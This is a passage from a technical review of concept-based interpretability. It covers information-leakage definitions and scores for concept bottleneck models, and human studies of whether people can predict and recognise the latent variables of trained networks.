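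GlanceNets also use open-set recognition, which detects inputs that differ too much from the training data so the model can reject them. A picture with a shape at the edge is unlike the training data of a network trained only on centred shapes. If the model rejects the picture, its readings never reach the classifier and cannot leak the shape's position. The 2022 paper reported that GlanceNets prevented leakage, and its subtitle describes them as "leak-proof".

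That label fits the whole system better than it fits the concepts. Rejecting a picture does not stop the encoder from confusing position with size, and the detector does not catch leaks on familiar pictures because it has no reason to reject them. GlanceNets treated leakage as a failure to generalise to new kinds of input. The 2023 paper by the same authors gives a definition that also covers familiar inputs.

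### Leakage as excess accuracy

The definition compares two predictors of a label Y that depends only on factors the concepts should ignore. One predictor sees the picture X only through the learned concepts M, and the other sees nothing and can only use the overall frequency of each label. Leakage is the difference between their best average log-likelihoods:

Λ = max_q E[log q(Y | X)] − max_r E[log r(Y)].

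The average is over pictures in which the ignored factors are set by intervention. If most squares in the data were near the top-right corner, even a perfect shape variable would help predict position. Setting position independently of shape removes this correlation, which is not leakage.

Suppose both corners are equally common. A predictor that sees nothing assigns each a probability of 0.5, which gives a log-likelihood of −1 bit. If the shape and size readings allow another predictor to be right 80% of the time, with 80% confidence on every picture, its log-likelihood is

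0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72.

The leakage is then 0.28 bits.

Marconato and colleagues prove two bounds in terms of mutual information:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G_ignored; Y).

The upper bound, 1 bit in this example, means that the concepts cannot reveal more about the label than the ignored factors determine. The lower bound is the information that the concepts contain about the label. If the encoder adds no randomness, Λ equals the lower bound.

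They also prove that aligned concepts do not leak. By D1, the readings depend only on shape, size and independent noise. Position is independent of all three, so the readings are independent of the label, and no predictor can use them to beat guessing. The proof requires only that the readings depend on no factors but their own, so it also works for blocks. The converse is false, because a variable that shuffles the sizes leaks nothing about position but is not aligned.

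The result offers a different explanation for leaks on familiar pictures. In an example the paper takes from Havasi and colleagues, a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur", which both animals share. Havasi and colleagues attributed the leakage to storing yes-or-no concepts as continuous numbers, while Marconato and colleagues attribute it to a lack of separation between those concepts and whatever else distinguishes the animals. The two explanations are compatible, because a continuous number can carry extra information, and a failure of D1 means that the network has used it to do so.

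### An inequality in the wrong direction

The preprint of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* goes further and infers that zero leakage about a label means the concepts contain no information about the ignored factors. This inference relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information. The preprint states the result as I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G_ignored), but the inequality runs the other way. The label depends on position alone, so whatever the concepts reveal about the label must come from what they reveal about position:

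I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G_ignored).

Zero on the left therefore allows a positive number on the right.

The corner test provides a counterexample. If x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions measured from the centre, an object is closer to the top-right corner than to the bottom-left whenever x + y is positive. If the "size" variable leaks x − y and nothing else about position, an object at (0.9, 0.4) and one at (−0.4, −0.9) both add 0.5 to the reading, although they are closest to opposite corners. When positions are spread evenly over the picture, each value of x − y is as likely under one label as under the other. The variable then has zero leakage about the label, although it reveals where the object lies along the other diagonal.

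The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* repeats the step. The mistake does not affect the bounds or the proof that aligned concepts don't leak, since neither relies on it. But it does affect how to read a test result, because passing on one label does not establish that the concepts don't leak. The argument would hold if the label were the position itself. With a separate label value for each of the 1,024 positions in dSprites, the lower bound becomes I(M; position) ≤ Λ, so zero leakage would rule out any information about position.

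### Four scores for trained models

In most trained models, the label is the task the model was built for, and it legitimately depends on the concepts. Later scores therefore compare the learned concepts ĉ with the true concepts c.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a learned concept has about the label y:

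CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two learned concepts have about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts. Subtracting the true values avoids penalising a model for correlations between the concepts themselves.

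Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use conditional mutual information instead:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage here is the information that the learned concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. To estimate this information, a researcher trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned concepts together, then compares their average log losses.

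The scores can conflict. In the table, c₁ and c₂ are independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time. The variable named c₂ stores the concept c₂ except where noted.

| The variable named c₁ stores | Label | CTL₁ | ICL | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | c₁ or c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c₁ and c₂ | c₁ or c₂ | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0 |
| c₁ and a hidden factor | the hidden factor | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
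| c₂ (the variable named c₂ stores c₁) | c₁ or c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional information in the second row is zero because c₁ and c₂ together determine the label, so the learned concepts add no further information about it. This score detects only information from outside the list of concepts. In the last row the names are swapped, yet every score is zero. Leakage scores therefore cannot replace concept accuracy, which would reveal the swap because each variable would be right only half the time.

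Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, propose a fourth score, LEAK. They rank the k concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ learned concepts and another on the first ℓ true ones. The gap between their F₁ scores (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) shows how much the learned concepts help beyond what they should:

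LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0), where Z = 1 − the average F₁ with true concepts.

For example, suppose three concepts give F₁ scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with true values, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 with learned ones. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.17. Z is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.5. Because the classifiers are linear, the score can miss information that a concept stores in a more complicated form.

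### Perfect accuracy with misaligned concepts

Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of bottleneck models that looked almost identical by ordinary measures, then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should not hurt an aligned model, since correct concepts are at least as good as predicted ones. The last column shows how far the resulting accuracy fell below that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. λ is the weight of concept accuracy relative to label accuracy in training.

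| Images and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D Shapes, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3D Shapes, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The last model makes no detectable mistakes about either the concepts or the label, but replacing its concept values with the correct ones lowers its accuracy by 67 percentage points. The final classifier must have been using information other than whether each concept was present. For example, a concept counts as "present" whenever its value exceeds 0.5, so 0.6 and 0.9 could both mean "present" but indicate different labels. An intervention that sets the value to 1 removes that difference.

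CTL and ICL both indicated more leakage in the worse model of each pair. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation between CTL and the loss with true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In every setting, it was higher than the correlation for the oracle impurity score, an earlier measure based on small networks trained to predict each concept from the other concepts' variables. ICL had a higher correlation than the oracle impurity score in only five of the eight settings. The correlations for CTL and ICL were weakest on photographs of skin lesions (0.49 and 0.41, respectively), so the two scores are less informative on at least one kind of medical image.

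The conditional score has been validated less extensively. Makonnen and colleagues generated data with 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, and between 500 and 10,000 examples. They controlled how many features went into the true concepts and how many leaked into the learned ones. In nearly every setting, the estimated leakage fell as fewer features leaked, most consistently when the classifiers were boosted decision trees (XGBoost). Random forests often gave negative estimates, although real information cannot be negative. The experiment shows that the score usually ranks levels of leakage correctly, but not that its value is accurate.

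### What makes a model leak

Weak concept supervision is one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose, and Makonnen and colleagues saw the same trend in a preliminary test on trained models. However, leakage levelled off above zero, and once λ exceeded about 10, models often learned the label poorly or leaked more.

Leakage also depends on how the model stores concepts. Models that stored yes-or-no concepts as unbounded numbers leaked more than models that stored them as probabilities, even with strong supervision. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 and training the final classifier separately on true concepts brought CTL and ICL close to zero. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by construction. Makonnen and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that even rounded concepts can leak, though less. Part of the disagreement is about whether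 leakage means information that is present or information that the model uses. A classifier trained only on true concepts has not learned to use leaked information, but the information may still be there. For example, if a network mistakes ellipses for hearts mainly on the right side of the picture, its errors reveal something about position. This would count as leakage under the 2023 definition, which allows a new classifier to be trained to detect the pattern.

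Leakage can also occur when concepts are missing or the final classifier is too simple for the task. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 kinds of model, because the remaining variables encoded the missing information. When they gave a linear final classifier a task that was not a linear function of the concepts, leakage increased in seven of nine. A simple final classifier can therefore make the concepts less trustworthy, even though it makes the last step easier to follow.

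Concept embedding models leak because of their design. They represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which differ from picture to picture. Training only requires the vectors to predict the concept, so they can also carry other information. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts left the models' accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little. Stronger concept supervision also increased the information that each vector held about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues count all of this as leakage, but their score for vectors does not subtract the true correlations between concepts, so some of the increase may be legitimate.

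### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Expert labels are expensive, so many recent bottleneck models get concept labels from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Debole and colleagues compared one model trained on expert labels with four that used foundation models. CLIP scores how well a description fits a picture, Grounding DINO locates described objects, and LLaVA answers questions about pictures. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in 3D Shapes, predict the listed gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes, and identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. The table gives the LEAK scores.

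| Source of concept labels | 3D Shapes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scores used directly | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, scores used for training | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No source of labels is best everywhere, and a low leakage score can be misleading. The Grounding DINO model leaks least on 3D Shapes, but its F₁ score for the label is only 0.52, close to random, so its concepts may leak little because they contain little useful information. The model trained on CLIP scores has an F₁ score of 0.96 on 3D Shapes, nearly as good as the expert-labelled model's 0.99, but its score for concept accuracy is 0.31 against 0.99, so it finds the red pill without recognising most of the concepts it reports.

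Labelling errors explain part of this. On 3D Shapes, CLIP's labels had an average precision and recall of only about 0.3, perhaps because computer-drawn scenes are unlike its training data. On birds, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, and the model trained on its labels predicted concepts much more accurately than those trained on CLIP's. Debole and colleagues did not test larger models, which might label better. But better labels alone would not eliminate leakage, since the model trained on expert labels leaked in all three tasks.

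### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model that has no concept for scales cannot reliably recognise reptiles from its other concepts. In such cases I(Y; X | C) is above zero, so the picture X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C lack. A model without leakage has to discard this information, however well it is trained.

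The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that stores the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the remainders contain everything about the label that the concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), so what concept i adds about the label is in the part that a person edits.

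To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong labels after all the concepts have been set to their true values. The remainders then only need to supply what the true concepts lack, and the final classifier has to respond to the edited parts. No penalty directly targets localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization emerges because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the edited parts is simpler than storing the same concepts again elsewhere.

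The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model had 500 additional unnamed variables, and a model with minimal leakage had just those 22.

| Measure | Hybrid model with the penalty | Model with minimal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also improved when people corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights in the hybrid and in the minimal-leakage model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two training runs of the minimal-leakage model shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky hybrid is as interpretable as the minimal-leakage model and far more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the claim that leakage makes models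 less interpretable cannot be tested until its proponents define interpretability.

This is a strong argument against a blanket ban, because corrections can still be useful when there is leakage, and an accurate model with partial explanations may be a better choice than an inaccurate one.

Espinosa Zarlenga says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions. Those who want leak-free concepts can reply that if every decision passes through 22 clean concepts, a person can reconstruct each decision from them, including the wrong ones. The missing concepts make such a model inaccurate but not opaque. The hybrid is right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the other model gets wrong, and its 22 named concepts probably cannot explain most of those successes. Comparing the five largest weights does not settle this, since 500 smaller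 weights can together outweigh them.

The distinction matters most when a wrong explanation is dangerous. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. If the "tumour grade" variable also encodes spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase that information. Parisini and colleagues recommend collecting more concepts or, if that is impossible, concluding that the data do not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help models rely on accidental correlations, but regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. That is true, but one of the reasons for using a bottleneck is to avoid relying on such correlations.

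### Leakage inside blocks and across them

Whether shared information counts as leakage also depends on how the person groups the concepts. The earlier diagonal encoder stores position as M₁ = (x + y)/√2 and M₂ = (x − y)/√2. If the person labels M₁ "horizontal position", it leaks information about vertical position. When x and y are independent and spread evenly around the centre, one can predict from M₁ alone whether the object is in the upper half of the picture and be right 75% of the time. If the person instead labels the pair "position", nothing has leaked, because both coordinates belong to that concept. If M₁ also helped to predict the object's size, that would be leakage under either labelling, because size belongs to another block.

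Like the disentanglement scores, ICL therefore has to be computed for whole blocks. It would then ignore information shared within a block, but would still have to subtract the true dependence between blocks. That subtraction is difficult because the number of variables biases estimates of mutual information. Parisini and colleagues dropped it for concept embedding models for this reason, since the learned vectors had many dimensions and the true concepts had only one.

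Block alignment also narrows the dispute over benign leakage. The hybrid's 500 unnamed variables are outside the interpretable blocks, so they do not violate the definition. Its 22 named variables could be perfectly aligned even though they explain only part of each decision. In a concept embedding model, the extra information is in the vectors named after the concepts. This violates D1 unless that information belongs to the same block.

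However, benign leakage does not guarantee alignment, because localization concerns only information about the label. Suppose the variable for "black wings" also changes with the colour of the sky, and the sky's colour carries no information about the species. Localization can still hold, since the variable adds the right amount of information about the label, but D1 fails because changing the sky's colour changes a variable that is supposed to describe the wings.

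## Studies of what people can predict

Only experiments with people can show whether a block satisfies D2, the requirement that a person can predict its readings. Psychologists have long studied how people learn numerical relations from examples and which properties they perceive together. More recently, researchers have measured how well people can use or recognise the latent variables of trained networks.

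### Learning a relation from examples

In a function-learning experiment, a person sees a value of one quantity, predicts the matching value of another, and then sees the correct answer. After many trials, the person makes predictions for new values without seeing the answers. This resembles learning to read a latent variable, where the concept is the first quantity and the reading is the second.

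*Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, a 1997 review chapter by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, ranks relations by how hard they are to learn. From easiest to hardest, they are straight lines, other functions that always rise, functions that always fall, functions that change direction, and periodic functions, which rise and fall repeatedly. People also learn a smooth relation faster than an arbitrary pairing of the same inputs and outputs, and the shuffled Variable B presents roughly that kind of arbitrary pairing.

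The evidence for some of this ranking is limited. Only one experiment compared a periodic function with one that changes direction once, although the difference was large. The advantage of straight lines over curves depends on the units. In one study, it appeared only after the researchers converted both quantities to logarithms.

Much of the evidence comes from Byun's *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* and DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel's *Extrapolation* (1997). The table gives people's average errors in these experiments, as compiled by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues in *A rational model of function learning* (2015). The experiments differ in their details, so comparisons are safest within a row.

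| Experiment | Straight line | Rising curves | Turns once | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun, 1A | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.39 | – | – |
| Byun, 1B | 0.20 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Byun, 2 | 0.18 | – | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| DeLosh and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | – |

For single variables, D2 accepts any function that always rises or always falls, and the table broadly supports this choice. The exception is an S-shaped curve, which led to the error of 0.39 in the first row. That is 2.6 times the error for a straight line in the same experiment. In Byun's second experiment, the error for the function that turns once was only 1.6 times the error for a straight line. So a function that D2 accepts can be about as hard to learn as one it rejects.

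People's first guesses also reflect their expectations, usually following a rising straight line even when the true relation is curved. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person's answers became the next person's training examples, forming a chain. The chains tended to end at a rising line through zero, whether they began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points. This gives some support to the stricter condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which requires a variable to rise with its concept.

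One possible reason is that rising lines are common in everyday life. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used a language model to generate realistic function-learning problems. About 75% were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines rose. These frequencies match the order of difficulty, though the generated problems may differ from those people encounter.

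### Beyond the examples

"Anticipating" a reading can mean predicting one between known readings or one outside their range. DeLosh and colleagues tested both with 108 students, who each learned a linear, exponential or quadratic function from 200 trials. Training inputs ran from 30 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 points on a 250-point scale. For new inputs inside the training range it was 3.2, so students predicted these almost as accurately as the examples they had learned.

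Outside that range, most people continued in the right direction but made systematic errors. Their predictions were too low for the line and too high for the two curves. The quadratic function was

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12,

so the training examples covered only outputs from about 177 to 210. Of the 36 students who learned it, 29 continued the curve downwards on both sides, five did so on one side only, and two kept repeating answers from training. At the two extremes, where the correct values are close to zero, the 29 predicted about 63 and 81 on average. A second experiment gave similar results with 24 students who were told only to learn individual pairs, not to look for a relation.

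Two people can see the same readings and expect different things next. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, people learned a V-shaped function. Beyond the training range, some people are known to continue the two arms of the V, while others turn back, making a zigzag. Both continuations fit every training example. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a finite list of readings never determines a general diffeomorphism. Byun found that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when extrapolating, even after they had learned the training function.

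People's predictions also depend on how the readings are displayed. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, assigned 322 people to one of three functions and one of three displays. Everyone saw 40 examples in increasing order and then made 40 predictions beyond them. The displays were a scatter plot that kept all the examples visible, a scatter plot whose points disappeared after each answer, and bars. The average error was 0.11 for a straight line, 0.14 for a quadratic that rose throughout the range, and 0.24 for a periodic function. It was 0.10 when the examples stayed visible and 0.19 with either of the other displays, so the difference came from having to remember the examples rather than from the display format.

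Many people successfully continued a periodic curve when they could see all the examples. Someone might therefore be able to simulate a map from concept to reading with a chart of it, but not from memory. D2 does not specify whether the person has a chart.

None of these experiments used latent variables, so applying their results to D2 is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for a block with one concept and one variable, since the task is nearly the same, but much weaker for larger blocks. Most function-learning theory concerns a single input, but a person who reads position from two blended variables has to handle two inputs and two outputs at once.

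### Properties that people perceive together

Psychology also offers a way to decide which concepts belong in one block. In the 1970s, Wendell Garner studied how quickly people sort cards by one property while another varies. When people sort patches of colour by brightness, irrelevant changes in saturation slow them down, but they sort faster if saturation changes in step with brightness. Garner called such properties integral. He called properties separable if people can attend to either and ignore the other, as with the size of a circle and the angle of a line drawn across it.

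Judgements of similarity also differ between separable and integral properties. Suppose two objects differ by 3 units on one property and 4 on another. If the properties are separable, people usually perceive a total difference close to the sum, 7. If they are integral, the perceived difference is closer to the straight-line distance, 5.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built on this distinction in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), which defines a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Colour, for example, is a domain made up of hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors also proposed that natural properties such as "red" occupy convex regions of a domain, so any colour between two reds is also red.

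Treating each domain as a block is an inference, since Garner and Gärdenfors were not writing about latent variables. It would give the undefined term "semantically compatible" an experimental test. Concepts could share a block if people perceive them as integral. Hue and brightness would pass, as would horizontal and vertical position, since Garner and Gary Felfoldy found that the two coordinates of a dot are integral. The shape of a nose and the colour of the sky presumably would fail.

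Rotating the axes inside a block leaves straight-line distances unchanged but changes the sum of the differences along the axes. A 45-degree rotation turns differences of 3 and 4 into 4.95 and 0.71. The straight-line distance is still 5, but the sum falls from 7 to 5.66. This suggests that the earlier diagonal encoder, which blends horizontal and vertical position, would preserve perceived similarity. A blend of position and size would distort it if people perceive those as separable.

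Even when similarity is preserved, people may still be unable to predict readings. People have trouble attending to integral properties separately, so someone who experiences a colour as a single impression may find it harder to work out how hue and brightness each contribute to a reading. The grouping that looks most natural could therefore make D2 harder to satisfy when the variables inside the block are blended, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

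### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people sliders that each controlled one latent variable. The screen showed a target picture and a second picture, which a decoder updated as the sliders moved. People had to adjust the sliders to make the second picture match the target.

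To do this efficiently, a person who wants the shape to grow has to know which slider to move, in which direction and how far. D2 concerns this knowledge. But the task measures prediction only indirectly, because the display also shows how close the match is. People can therefore succeed by trial and error, moving one slider until the match stops improving and then trying the next.

The main experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. It compared three models with five latent variables each:

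- a ground-truth model whose sliders set the true factors, such as size and horizontal position;
- an ordinary autoencoder, which tends to scramble the factors;
- a variational autoencoder, which learns a distribution over its latent variables and keeps it close to a simple preset one.

Ninety people recruited online took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and task. Those who did the slider task attempted five targets with every model and could skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort. A further experiment on handwritten digits used seven targets and 105 people, 15 for each of seven models. The table gives the results for the models with five continuous variables.

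| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
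| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | – | 73% | 3.4 |

The gap in completion between the ground-truth model and the autoencoder was very large. It averaged about 2.2 times its standard deviation across people for dSprites and 1.7 times for Sinelines, judging by the reported t values (8.5 and 6.4, with 15 people each). The variational autoencoder came between the two on both datasets, but its differences from them were only marginally significant.

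Among the models tested on the digits, β-TCVAE encourages statistically independent variables, and its semi-supervised version also uses labels to store the digit's identity in a separate variable. InfoGAN tries to separate identity from style without labels. The models' order by completion rate matches what researchers in the field would expect, but the middle of the ranking depends on the measure. For instance, people rated the variational autoencoder slightly harder than the ordinary one. Only the semi-supervised model's advantage over the ordinary autoencoder is clear, at about 1.4 standard deviations in completion rate.

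The experiment probably understates that advantage because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed all seven digit targets, which removed more people for the harder models. With ten continuous variables, they retained 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model but only 42% for the autoencoder.

### Solving a task without understanding the model

As a baseline, the same paper used a task closer to those in earlier interpretability studies. People saw a picture and guessed whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed other pictures, either grouped by the variable's value or arranged in rows along which the value gradually changed.

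This task did not rank the models reliably. On dSprites with grouped pictures, people were right 75% of the time for the ground-truth model and 61% for the autoencoder. On Sinelines the order reversed, with 65% for the ground-truth model and 81% for the autoencoder. Three people who thought aloud in a pilot said they simply matched pictures by eye. The autoencoder's examples for "low" and "high" sometimes lacked variety, which made matching easy whatever the variable meant.

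Among the ground-truth variables, accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope, but near the 33% expected from guessing for rotation and wave phase. A rotation just above zero looks almost the same as one just below a full turn, yet the first counts as "low" and the second as "high". Storing the angle as a cosine and a sine would avoid this, but people would then have to read two variables together.

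The variational autoencoder for dSprites stored position and size mainly in three variables, and shape and rotation in the other two. In the think-aloud sessions, one participant was confused to find that two of the sliders moved the object diagonally, which led to more random experimenting within each group. This is a reason to doubt that diagonal encoders are easy to follow, but the relation was also nonlinear, which may have caused the confusion instead.

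The difficulty ratings suggest that mixing within a group matters more widely. The variational autoencoders for dSprites and Sinelines had the same disentanglement score, but people found the dSprites model much harder. The datasets seem about equally hard, because their ground-truth models received similar ratings. The Sinelines model had separate sliders for slope and height. Ross and colleagues suggest mixing as a possible explanation for the difference, which fits the idea that people need D2 as well as separation.

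People who understood a model could go through the sliders once, knowing in advance which way to move each one. In a separate study of ten students working on digits, participants who labelled the semi-supervised model's variables often chose similar words. All ten found that model easier to understand than the autoencoder.

### Predicting where a feature responds

Sliders work for models that can generate pictures and have few variables. Large vision models usually can't generate pictures and have many variables. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, show people what activates a feature and ask them to find that feature in a new picture. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a long list.

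An older method showed people pictures that explained a feature, then asked which of two new pictures would strongly activate it. Colin and colleagues checked this method by replacing the explanatory pictures with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could rule out the wrong picture without understanding the feature. Subtracting these baselines reversed the models' ranking. With the original explanatory pictures, people had scored 83% for the first model and 80% for the second, but this was 23 points above the baseline for the first and 27 for the second.

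In the new task, each person sees an artificial image that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs that also do so, and heatmaps showing where it responds. They then click where they expect a response in another photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose heat is no higher than at the click, and p_μ the same share for the average heat. A click at above-average heat scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

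If p_μ is 0.7, a click at p = 0.85 scores 0.75. A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, which the paper treats as chance. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, or 0.40 in this example, so the baseline still varies somewhat between features.

In a companion task, people describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence. A sentence-comparison model measures how similar different people's descriptions are. The two tasks had 377 participants in total after quality checks. The table combines their results with measures of how often each model matches people's judgments of which images are similar. These measures come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026). Fine-grained similarity concerns small visual differences, and coarse-grained similarity concerns broad categories.

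| Model | Finding the feature | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) | Fine-grained match | Coarse-grained match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 85.1% | 40.8% |

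The two ViT models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, and all of them scored below ViT-B, which is similar in size. Better performance on ordinary vision tasks was not associated with more understandable features.

People felt most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at finding its features and agreed least about what those features meant. Asking people whether they understand a map is therefore not enough to test D2.

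The task is a limited test of alignment because people indicate where a feature responds, not how strongly. The results therefore show more about what the feature means than about whether people can predict its readings. People may also click on the main object without understanding the feature, which would favour features that respond to objects.

### Are models matched to human judgments easier to understand?

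*Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports a study in which 119 people tried to find features from DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. The median scores were 71.2 for DINOv2, 78.1 for DINOv3 and 86.8 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model scored significantly higher than both others, but its accuracy at classifying photographs was 77%, against 84% for the original DINOv2.

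The fine-tuning used fine-grained judgments. Yet across the six models in the table, coarse-grained agreement with people predicted how well they could find features (r = 0.84), while fine-grained agreement did not (r = −0.41).

The results are compatible because the six-model comparison cannot show the effect of a large increase in agreement. Fine-tuning raised DINOv2's fine-grained agreement from 86.8% to 95.5%, while the six models differ by only about four points and none comes near 95%. Fine-tuning also made features respond to smaller regions of the picture, and in the six-model study such focused features were the easiest to find and describe. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped by making features more focused rather than more human-like.

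The evidence for coarse-grained agreement is weaker than it first appears. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes the correlation of 0.84 as Spearman, but it is the Pearson correlation of the published scores. Their Spearman correlation is 0.77, which is not statistically significant with six models. The two six-model papers also report identical test statistics for the clicking task, so they seem to use the same responses and do not independently confirm each other.

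These studies also use "alignment" in a different sense from D1 and D2. The distances in a model's representation can match people's judgments of which pictures are similar even when every latent variable mixes several concepts, because rotating the representation does not change those distances.

### Recognising one concept in two models

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, study matches between the concepts of two models, or between concepts for two kinds of data such as images and text. Let x₁ and x₂ be two representations of the same input. The functions ψ₁ and ψ₂ turn them into lists of concept values, and δ₂ converts such a list back into a representation of the second kind. The paper distinguishes two properties:

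- *Translation* means that δ₂(ψ₁(x₁)) = x₂, so the first model's concepts can rebuild the second model's representation.
- *Concept consistency* means that ψ₁(x₁) = ψ₂(x₂), so the concepts themselves match one to one.

Either can hold for each input or only for the overall distribution. Suppose half of all pictures are red and half are blue. A model whose "red" concept responds to the blue ones instead has the right distribution but misclassifies every picture.

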